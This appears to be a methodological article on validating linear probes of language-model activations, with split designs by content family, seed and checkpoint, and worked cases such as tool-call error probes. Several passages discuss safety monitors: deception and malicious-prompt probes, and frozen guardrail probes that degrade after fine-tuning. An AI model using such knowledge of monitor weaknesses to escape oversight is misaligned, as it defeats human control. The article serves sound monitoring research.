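# Testing whether a probe generalises: separate splits for content families, random seeds and training checkpoints

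## Probes, activations and held-out data

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect a property of the text or of the model's answer. For example, it might detect whether a word is a noun, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is deceiving its user. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to computational linguistics, where it flourished between 2016 and 2019. Probes appeal to AI safety researchers because they use the model's activations and so don't depend on the model answering honestly.

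Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, recorded a language model's activations as it read true and false statements on six topics, then trained a small neural network to tell the two apart from those activations. The network's accuracy on topics left out of its training averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Critics soon found that it failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took this to suggest that such probes may pick up features that only correlate with truth in the training statements.

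### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part mostly moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In most of the probing work discussed here, an activation is the value of that sum at one layer and one token position. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. In the K2-Horizon family (K2 Team, 2026), the smallest model has 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers, and the largest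 has 61 layers and activations of 6,144.

Anyone who trains a probe must therefore choose where to read activations. Many studies choose the token position at the end of the statement. Each position receives information only from itself and the positions before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark checked this choice on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and swapped in activations, one position and layer at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. They measured how far each swap moved the output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark trained their probes there.

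The choice of layer is less settled. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers of OPT-6.7b and got average accuracies from 64% at the last layer to 71% at the twentieth. Perhaps no choice is best for every kind of text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts and tested them on datasets they had not been trained on. Reading activations at the end of the whole prompt instead of the end of the user's message raised accuracy on one dataset from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on another from 71% to 29%. Because a probe's score depends on the layer and position, a report that omits them is hard to interpret.

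### From an activation to a score

A linear probe turns an activation into a score with one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each weight times the matching number in h. The bias b is a single number added to that sum, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, then w·h = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, the total is 0.7, and p = sigmoid(0.7), which is about 0.67. If the probe's task is to recognise true statements, it classifies this one as probably true.

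Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for examples labelled positive and low for those labelled negative. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average training activation from every h and leave out b. In one version, Marks and Tegmark skip the fitting and set w to the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones. In every case w defines a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers in this area use the term "truth directions".

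The linear probe in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) has 4,096 weights and a bias. With that many parameters and only a few hundred training examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Researchers instead set some labelled examples aside as test data, fit the probe on the rest, and report its score on the test data.

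The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if a probe scores two true statements at 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones at 0.7 and 0.2, there are four pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse.

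AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can keep its AUROC under new conditions and still need a new threshold. If all four scores in the example halved, to 0.45, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.1, the AUROC would still be 0.75. But a user who calls everything above 0.5 "true" would now call every statement false, and accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%.

A high test score shows that the probe can extract information about the property from the activations. Later layers may not use that information, so the score doesn't establish that it affects the model's output. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists the method's reliance on correlation among the standing criticisms of probing.

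### The random split and the content family

The simplest way to set aside test data is to split the examples at random, training the probe on, say, 80% of them and testing it on the other 20%. This is a sound test of how the probe would do on more examples of the same kind, because the training and test sets differ only by chance. For the same reason, any incidental feature that correlates with the label in the training set also correlates with it in the test set, so a probe that relies on that feature will pass.

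Fomin's data combine 18 datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe that only recognises the style of a company's e-mail archive can label everything in that style harmless and always be right. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits that mixed all the datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. The lower score is still far above chance, so the probe had learned something that generalises to new datasets. However, the probability of ranking a malicious prompt below a harmless one rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

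Fomin held out whole datasets, which are one kind of content family. A content family is a group of examples that share a source, template, topic or scenario, and that the researcher keeps whole when splitting the data. Three of the datasets that Bürger and colleagues used make a convenient example:

| Content family | Example statement | Label | Statements in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Bhopal is in India. | true | 1,496 |
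| Translations | The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'. | false | 354 |
| Inventors | Galileo Galilei lived in Italy. | true | 406 |

If a researcher pools these statements and splits them at random, nearly every test statement closely resembles some training statements, with the same sentence frame and often the same country. Training on cities and translations and testing on inventors removes this overlap, because the frame and subject of the test statements are absent from the training data. The probe can then succeed only by using something that the inventor statements share with the others. Bürger and colleagues ran this kind of test on six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements, leaving out one topic at a time. Their logistic regression probes averaged about 95% accuracy on the omitted topic.

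A probe that works on a new topic may still fail on a new sentence form. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated statements of the same kind. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, so they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled both. The researchers conclude that the early-layer probes may capture surface features of the sentence rather than its truth.

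One can also test how accurate a classifier is when it uses wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for one of Marks and Tegmark's results, in which probes trained on plain and negated city statements labelled negated translations with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99. A classifier that saw only the surface form of the same training statements scored 0.50 on the translations, which is chance. In this case at least, the probes needed something beyond the wording to label new text accurately.

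### Training stages, checkpoints and seeds

So far the text has changed while the language model has stayed fixed. But a model also changes during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint may later be used on a different version of the model.

Developers start from random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. This produces a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models are generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, and trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference training, developers use comparisons between responses to make the preferred kind more likely. They can do this directly, or they can first train a second model to predict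 the preferences and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the second route as the standard recipe for learning from human feedback. The score in reinforcement learning can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a task succeeded.

Real pipelines have more steps, and their order varies. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, further training on about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, an extension to longer inputs, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and finally reinforcement learning. The K2 Team put its largest model through reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning last. A phrase like "after fine-tuning" is therefore too vague to identify the model in a probing result.

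A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one point in its training. Liu and colleagues released one for each of their six stages, and the K2 Team released 380 across six models. Checkpoints of the same model normally have activations of the same length, so a probe trained on one will run on another without an error message, but the property it detects may no longer lie along the same direction. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe trained at one checkpoint degrades when researchers apply it to another. Fitting a new probe at the second checkpoint is a different test whose result means something different.

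A probe's results can also depend on the random seed, the number from which a computer generates a repeatable sequence of "random" numbers. In pretraining, the seed controls the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, using the same code, settings and source text but different seeds. Probes for seven linguistic properties behaved similarly across the runs, though two of the fifty runs had unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in training error. The models were small, with at most 410 million weights, and the properties were ones such as part of speech and sentiment, so the result may not hold for a deception probe on a large model. A probing experiment also has its own seeds, for splitting the data and training the probe.

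A probe that still scores well after one kind of change, whether to the text, the seed or the checkpoint, may score poorly after another. If Fomin reshuffled the prompts with a hundred different seeds, every shuffle would still put all the datasets in both the training and test data, so a steady 0.996 would not reveal the drop to 0.912. Likewise, a probe that is trained on cities and works on inventors has been tested on only one set of weights, which fine-tuning may later change. Each kind of change therefore needs its own test, which fits the probe on one content family, seed or checkpoint and scores it on another.

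## Deciding which claim the test must support

Which of these tests a researcher needs depends on the claim, so it makes sense to settle the claim before splitting any data.

### A notation for scores

A simple notation makes these tests harder to confuse. Write a probe's score as

R(F → F′, s → s′, c → c′)

F stands for the content families in the training data, s for the random seed and c for the checkpoint. The symbols after the arrows are the families, seed and checkpoint used in testing. R can be AUROC, accuracy or any other measure. F → F means only that the test examples come from the same families as the training data, not that the researcher tests on the training examples.

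The arrows also distinguish a frozen probe, which the researcher fits once and applies unchanged elsewhere, from a refitted probe, which the researcher trains from scratch with the same recipe. Moving a frozen probe from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2 is 1 → 2, while refitting it at checkpoint 2 is 2 → 2 because the training activations also come from checkpoint 2.

Anyone reporting a seed test has to say which seed changed. The split seed determines how the examples are divided, the probe seed is used in training the probe, and the model seed is used in training the language model. A new split seed or probe seed produces a new probe, so the test is to train and evaluate a probe for each seed and look at the spread of results. A probe can be trained with one seed and tested with another, without retraining, only if these are model seeds.

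Changing none of the arguments gives the ordinary random-split score. Changing one or several gives four further tests:

| What changes | Score | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R(A → A, 1 → 1, c₁ → c₁) | The probe works on new examples from the families in its training data. |
| Family | R(A → B, 1 → 1, c₁ → c₁) | The probe works on family B without any training examples from it. |
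| Seed | R(A → A, s → s, c₁ → c₁) for many values of s | The result doesn't depend on a lucky value of the seed that varied. |
| Checkpoint | R(A → A, 1 → 1, c₁ → c₂) | The frozen probe still works on familiar content after the training between c₁ and c₂. |
| Several at once | for example R(A → B, 1 → 1, c₁ → c₂) | The frozen probe works on unfamiliar content at the later checkpoint. |

The joint test in the last row is still needed when a probe has passed the others. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each of two inferences isn't automatically good evidence for the two in sequence. Suppose a probe's score adds up two signals, one for truth in general and one for a turn of phrase that happens to accompany true statements in family A. The phrase is missing from family B, but the truth signal is enough for the probe to pass the family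 test. Fine-tuning then moves the truth signal to a direction that the probe doesn't read and leaves the phrase signal where it was. The probe still does well on family A, so it passes the checkpoint test too. On family B after fine-tuning, it has neither signal, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes a joint test like this, but with a different language model instead of a later checkpoint. It uses "anchored" probes, which describe an activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. When trained on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, and tested on another, GSM8K, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.753 on the same model, compared with 0.630 for standard probes. When the model changed too, the anchored probes' AUROC was still 0.074 higher than that of a standard probe for which only the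 data changed. Transfer was less reliable for probes that detect harmful content.

### One trained model, or a way of training models

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about an artifact from claims about a procedure. An artifact is one trained model, and a procedure is the method used to produce it, including the architecture, the training data and the way of choosing initial weights. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. They then trained a small network on each frozen model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, which is similar to training a probe.

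The network's accuracy hardly depended on the pretraining seed, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but its gender bias did. Sellam and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's bias for each occupation and that occupation's actual gender balance, which ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from training the small network, but much of it came from the pretraining seed. A researcher with only one of the 25 models could therefore have reported almost no bias or a strong one, and either report would have been correct for that model. A claim about the procedure needs several model seeds, and Sellam and colleagues provide a statistical method for testing it, the Multi-Bootstrap.

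A claim about a procedure must also specify what should recur from one model to the next. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that attend to the preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four small models. These heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position in the model varied considerably more across seeds than their timing did. The same distinction applies to probes. Refitting the probe on each model (s′ → s′) can show that every model trained by a given recipe has a linear truth signal. Showing that the signal lies along the same direction in all of them is a much harder test, because a probe fitted on one model must work on the others without refitting (s → s′).

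### These prompts, or this kind of content

The text raises the same problem as the model. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, trace it to what the psychologist Herbert Clark in 1973 called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. If people perform a task equally well on nouns and verbs, one experimenter can pick a set of each and find that people do better on the nouns, while another picks different words and finds the reverse. Both results can be statistically significant and hold up with new participants, as long as each experimenter keeps the same words. The mistake is to treat the participants as a sample but the chosen words as the whole language.

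Ball and colleagues then show the fallacy in GPT-4. They asked it how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right on 48.2% of 500 random lists, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Rewording the question raised accuracy to 76.2%, and replacing the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The margin of error covered only new random lists of the same two words, with the question worded the same way. This statistical point still holds, although GPT-4 is long outdated.

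A probe's margin of error has the same limit. Testing on 406 statements about inventors gives a fairly precise estimate for further statements about inventors. But for topics in general, those statements are a sample of one, and the six topics of Bürger and colleagues are a sample of six. Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, finds that researchers throughout psychology ignore this limit. Few treat their stimuli, tasks or research sites as samples, even when they clearly intend to generalise beyond them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) notes that psychologists and linguists have since turned to statistical models that allow for variation between items as well as between people.

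### A company and a scientist

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company's claim is that a specific probe works on a specific model for the requests that users will send. Supporting that claim requires tests on content families that resemble the expected requests. Kramár and colleagues made every test set differ in kind from the training and validation data. One probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of the attacks in short prompts but 88% of those in very long ones.

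The company doesn't need to vary the model seed, because it deploys only one model. But it can benefit from trying many probe seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. This typically lowered their weighted error rate by only 0.003, whereas moving from a simple linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. Choosing the best seed gives the company a small improvement, provided the gain holds on fresh data. A scientist estimating how well such probes usually work would overstate their performance by reporting the best of 100.

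The company does need a checkpoint test whenever it updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and scored them again after various updates to the models. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, did so in 43%. AUROC alone isn't enough, because the company acts on scores above a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), checking how the probe ranked prompts missed most of the damaging updates, but measuring the false alarm rate at the deployed threshold, on prompts known to be harmless, caught most of them. If an update also brings new kinds of traffic, for example because the model now accepts longer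 prompts, the company needs the joint test.

The claim that language models represent truth along a linear direction covers many models and many kinds of statement, so testing it requires several content families in each of several models, with a probe refitted on every model. Training models from separate seeds would also help to show whether the result is a property of the training recipe rather than of a single run. Testing a frozen probe across checkpoints matters only if the claim includes the direction staying the same during training.

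Results so far suggest that the claim is too broad as it stands:

- Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy was 7% in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. *How High Is 0.6?* adds that a classifier using only the wording would score 0%, because the verbal cues reverse.
- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes from several question-answering datasets on one another, using three models. Probes transferred only within clusters of related tasks.
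- In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), more capable models represented truth more consistently when statements were negated.
- Poulis and colleagues found that merely instructing the model to judge correctness changed how well truth probes generalised.

Testing more models would help, but it isn't obvious which ones to choose because, as Trott points out, nobody has a clear account of what a representative sample of language models would be. A scientist can at least name the models and tasks the claim covers.

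### A worked case: predicting errors in tool calls

In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) vary the seed, the checkpoint and the dataset for one type of probe, which predicts errors in a language model's tool calls. In a tool call, the model uses another program, for example to fetch a database's performance figures. The model must fill in parameters such as the database's identifier and a start time, and it often gets them wrong. The probe is a logistic regression that uses the activation just before the model writes each value to predict whether the value will be correct. On ParamBench, their benchmark of 1,022 cloud-networking calls, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens.

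Refitting with ten random seeds gave 0.983 ± 0.003. Yu and colleagues don't specify what the seeds varied, but the seeds probably changed the data, either by splitting the examples differently or by having the model generate new answers. "Refitting" implies that the language model stayed the same. The probe's starting point is also unlikely to explain the variation, because a logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which it should reach from anywhere. If the seeds did change the data, the small spread means that the score depends little on which ParamBench data the probe gets. It doesn't show whether the score would hold for a language model retrained with another seed.

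The checkpoint test used frozen probes. A probe trained at one checkpoint scored 0.982 at the next, and scores for transfer among three checkpoints ranged from 0.948 to 0.986. A score of 0.948 is still good, but it means a 5.2% chance of ranking a wrong value above a correct one, nearly four times the 1.4% at 0.986. Yu and colleagues don't identify the three checkpoints, so readers can't tell how much training separated them.

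On NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested sequences of calls, AUROC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop for Qwen3-8B is about seventy times the ±0.003 from the seed test, so an unlucky seed is not a plausible explanation. The meaning of the drop depends on whether the probe was refitted on NESTFUL. If the ParamBench probe was applied unchanged, the score is R(P → N, 1 → 1, c₁ → c₁), where P is ParamBench and N is NESTFUL, and a probe trained on NESTFUL might still do well. If the probe was refitted, the score is R(N → N, 1 → 1, c₁ → c₁), and a linear probe can extract less about correctness from the activations on NESTFUL even when it is trained there.

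Yu and colleagues never state whether the 0.770 came from a frozen probe or from one trained on NESTFUL. A frozen probe seems more likely, because they list the probe's failure to transfer among their limitations and give the NESTFUL drop as their reason for training a separate probe on each dataset. That reason would make little sense if a probe trained on NESTFUL had itself scored 0.770. Reporting both probes' scores on NESTFUL would settle the question.

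Yu and colleagues also don't make clear what they mean by "in-domain" when they report the headline figure of 0.986. ParamBench has a family split, with 57 programming interfaces for training and 24 others for testing. If the figure comes from those 24, the probe had already generalised to new interfaces before it failed on a new dataset, but if it comes from cross-validation within the training set, the probe may not have.

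Here is how some possible summaries compare with the numbers:

| Summary sentence | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| Over ten refits on ParamBench, AUROC was 0.983 ± 0.003. | Yes. |
| The result holds whatever the random seed. | No. The ten seeds probably changed the probe's data, and nothing suggests that they changed the language model's training. |
| Frozen probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.948 across three checkpoints on ParamBench. | Yes. |
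| The probe doesn't need retraining when the model changes. | No. Three unidentified checkpoints can't stand for model updates in general, and Yu and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy degrades on a different model. |
| AUROC was much lower on NESTFUL than on ParamBench. | Yes, whether the probe was frozen or refitted. |
| On NESTFUL, the activations don't reveal whether a value will be correct. | No. Even 0.711 is well above chance, and if the probe was frozen, a refitted one might do better. |
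| The probe would do equally well on NESTFUL at the next checkpoint. | Unknown. Yu and colleagues report no test that changes the dataset and the checkpoint together. |

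## Building a split by content family

Building a split by content family, such as ParamBench's division by programming interface, takes six steps:

1. List what the examples share with one another.
2. Choose the kind of group that matches the claim.
3. Put each whole group on one side of the split.
4. Search for near-duplicates and translations that still cross the boundary.
5. Choose the layer, regularisation and threshold using only the training families.
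6. Hold out each family in turn, train on the others, and score the results.

### What the examples share

The relationships range from two versions of one sentence to membership of the same broad task:

| What examples share | Example of a group | Claim that calls for holding out such groups |
|---|---|---|
| Source item | Four answers to one logic question | The probe works on new questions. |
| Contrast pair | A passage with the correct date and the same passage with a wrong one | The probe works on new passages. |
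| Template | All statements of the form "The city of … is in …" | The probe works on new sentence forms. |
| Topic | Statements about inventors | The probe works on new topics. |
| Scenario | Stories set in a laboratory | The probe works in new settings. |
| Dataset | One public collection of malicious prompts | The probe works on text from new sources. |
| Task | School mathematics problems | The probe works on, say, logic puzzles too. |

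Examples from the same source item or contrast pair should stay on the same side of the split whatever the claim, because they are nearly copies of one another. So should activations of one prompt from several seeds or checkpoints. Which wider groups to hold out depends on the claim. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier detector of prompt attacks, was tested on held-out types of attack, but its training and test data came from the same datasets, so its results don't show whether it works on a new dataset.

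The same examples can also be grouped in more than one way. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built short stories in which something goes wrong, and trained probes to detect facts about each character, such as whether they acted intentionally. The stories have eight types of scenario, such as a company or a laboratory, and three types of relationship between the characters, such as a chain of command. The researchers held out scenario types, so all company stories were on the same side of the split, whatever the relationship. Chains of command can therefore appear in both the training and the test data, so the split tests the probes on new scenario types but not on new relationship types.

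A study can report results on several test sets side by side. *The Model's Tell* (2026) does this for probes that detect attempts to extract confidential text from a model's context. It uses an ordinary test set, one with new content, one with new attacks, and a "strict" one that presumably has both.

Reporting several levels is useful because a probe can fail a test that looks easier than one it passed. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and trained probes to tell the copies apart. Keeping all rows from a question on the same side of the split lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at worst. For four of the five models, probes trained on TruthfulQA questions kept their AUROC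 to within 0.007 on MMLU questions. Yet AUROC fell to near chance on paraphrases of the original questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction depends on how the questions are phrased, though this is hard to reconcile with the transfer to MMLU.

### When related examples end up on both sides

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect whether a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Each example has two versions, one with the original answer in the passage and one with a different answer. A random split often puts one version in the probe's training data and the other in the test data. With a random split, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

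To see why, write the activations of the two versions as

h(conflict) = u + v

h(no conflict) = u − v

Here u is what the two versions have in common, such as the question and most of the passage, and v is half the difference between them. Ignoring the bias, the probe scores them w·u + w·v and w·u − w·v, and a positive score means "conflict". If the conflict version is in the training data, training has to make its score positive. With thousands of weights and at most 852 activations to fit, it can do so largely through u, which is almost unique to this example. Suppose w·u = 0.8 and w·v = 0.3. The training version then scores 1.1, which is correct, but its partner in the test data scores 0.5, so the probe wrongly labels it "conflict" too.

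If both versions are in the training data, u contributes equally to both scores and can't separate them, so the probe has to rely on v. A strong signal in v also protects against the error. With w·v = 1, the partner would score −0.2 and the probe would label it correctly. Separated pairs should therefore do the most harm where there is little real signal, as at Yen's layer 8.

Putting related examples in both the training and test data can distort a probe's score. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used probes to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The probes read the internal states of Ouro, a "looped" language model that runs the same layers four times for each token. One probe labelled each reply separately. When replies were split at random, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data, and this probe's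 accuracy was 21.75%. Splitting by pair raised it to 54.9%.

Another of Kirin's probes used the difference between the two replies' activations, Δ. Each pair contributed two rows with opposite labels, Δ and −Δ. Because w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), a probe that labels one row correctly also labels the other correctly. Accuracy was 84.5% with rows split at random, and 61.5% after Kirin split by pair and also fixed an error that had cut off the ends of long conversations.

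Before finding the leak, Kirin had published the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies. When both probes rank the same pairs under the corrected split, the gap is 0.7 percentage points and may be zero. A score far below chance is therefore a reason to look for separated pairs, but it doesn't prove there are any, since the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues really did rank negated statements in reverse.

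Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports the same kind of leak in earlier versions of a companion study, which uses probes to predict whether Ouro's answers will be correct. Each source item had produced several rows, and a random split put rows from the same item in both the training and test data. Kirin now splits by question, and the code checks that no question has answers on both sides of the split.

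The companion study also had a leak, caused by its identifiers. Those for 195 mathematics items were based on row numbers, which repeated across subjects, so the same identifier could appear on both sides of the split. Accuracy at picking the best of several candidate answers was 0.669 with these items and 0.627 without them. A change in how Kirin counts ties explains 0.006 to 0.008 of the drop. Leakage may explain the rest, but the margin of error was almost 0.04, so some of it could be chance.

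Neighbouring positions in one text can be related in the same way. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. They trained linear probes to recover the "belief state", the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect. Belief states change slowly in these processes, so if positions are split at random, most test positions have a similar belief state to a nearby training position.

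Balcells and colleagues compared the random split with two stricter ones. In the contiguous split, the probe trained on the first fifth of a stretch of text and was tested on the rest. In the held-out split, it was tested on positions from a different sequence. The median R² was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the contiguous split and 0.976 with the held-out split, so the random split had inflated most results only slightly. The gap was larger for one setting of a process called Arch in the model Qwen3.5-9B, where R² was 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74 respectively.

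The researchers suggest that a short stretch of Arch may cover only some of the possible belief states, which would make the probe's training set too narrow. They haven't tested this. If they are right, part of the drop comes from less varied training data rather than the loss of leaked information. Training on short stretches from several sequences and testing on another would help separate the two explanations.

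Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted errors into worked arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them in five models. AUROC was at least 0.991 with ordinary folds, and keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed it by at most 0.003. The data contained contrast pairs, as Yen's did, but here the probes had a strong signal to use. The 500 problems came from only 12 templates, which the training and test folds almost certainly shared, so the result covers new problems but not new templates.

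### Near-duplicates and translations

Grouping accounts only for relationships the researcher has recorded. To find others, the researcher can match each test example with its most similar training example and read the closest pairs. If two examples are near-copies, the researcher should merge their families or drop one of the examples.

*Refnd* (2026) shows how much such overlap can matter, using biological sequences instead of activations. With a random split, a linear model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.599 with the true values, and a small neural network's had 0.664. On test sequences at least 80% identical to a training sequence, the correlations were 0.631 and 0.729. When a stricter split removed the overlap, the neural network no longer did better than the linear model. A comparison of linear and nonlinear probes could be misleading in the same way, because a flexible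 probe may gain more from test examples that nearly copy training examples.

The search should cover the text the model actually reads. Kirin's preference study cut each conversation to 384 tokens, at first by removing the end. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, so this could make them identical. After the cut, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs were identical, including any that were identical before.

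Datasets with different names may also overlap. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts using 29 public datasets, holding out each in turn. Their list of sources gives the same repository for two of the datasets, "Code Exercise" and "Python-Alpaca". This may be a mistake, but if it isn't, holding out one of the two leaves closely related or even identical prompts in the training data. All five types of probe were at least 99% accurate on both.

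A search for similar wording won't find translations. Yu, Kong and colleagues wrote their stories in both Chinese and English, so they trained and tested probes separately in each language. A researcher who wants one probe for both languages can instead put each story and its translation in the same family.

Shuffling the labels, a common check on probes, can't replace this search. *The Model's Tell* reports AUROCs close to 0.5 for probes trained on shuffled labels and takes this as evidence against contamination in the evaluation. But shuffling also gives near-copies unrelated labels, so memorising a training example doesn't help a probe classify its near-copy in the test data, even though it would help a lot with the true labels.

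### Choosing the layer, regularisation and threshold

Information about the held-out family can also leak through the researcher's choices. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the one with the best test score, they have used the test data to choose the probe. The score will then tend to be too high, even if the training set contains no examples from the held-out family.

This applies to preprocessing as well. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes good practice for probes that distinguish immediate from long-term options. The study keeps both members of each pair together, calculates the rescaling of activations from the training data alone, and applies the same rescaling to the test data. Kirin's companion study likewise uses only training and validation questions to set the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights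 that limits overfitting. It does this by cross-validation grouped by question.

With several families, choosing the layer and penalty needs its own loop inside the main one. Suppose there are eight families and the first is the test family. The researcher leaves out each of the other seven in turn, finds the layer and penalty with the best average score, retrains on all seven, and scores the first family once. The researcher then repeats this with each other family as the test family. With 32 layers and five penalties, selection takes 8 × 7 × 32 × 5 = 8,960 fits, which is manageable for logistic regressions. The eight final probes may use different layers, so their average score measures the selection and training procedure rather than any single probe.

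The inner loop should leave out whole families because the best layer for familiar content may be a poor choice for new content. For example, Yen trained probes on question answering and then applied them to a new task, in which the model split a biography with one altered year into separate claims. The probes had to distinguish claims where the model restored the true year from claims where it copied the altered one. Layer 20 was more accurate than layer 28 on held-out question answering (0.88 against 0.82). On the new task, layer 20 had an AUROC of only 0.63, while layer 28 reached 0.98.

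Yen's results do not establish that layer 28 was the right choice. Yen also scored the new task with random directions in place of trained probes, and at layer 28 the middle 95% of their AUROCs ran from 0.09 to 0.91. After correcting for the 21 layers examined, Yen found that only layer 28 beat the random directions, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. The probes were trained on a single dataset, so Yen had no second content family on which to choose a layer. Yen recommends reporting the results for every layer in such cases.

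Goel and colleagues aren't consistent about how they chose the layer for their grouped test. In the methods section they describe choosing it within the grouped folds, but the results caption gives the best layer from the ordinary folds. The choice probably makes little difference here because the AUROCs are above 0.99, but it could matter for a weaker probe.

A probe usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training examples' scores may fail on new data. Goel and colleagues used out-of-fold scores, in which each example's score comes from a probe that didn't train on it. One of their thresholds maximises the share of errors caught minus the share of false alarms, and another is the 99th percentile of scores for error-free text. For a test on new families, the folds should also be split by family.

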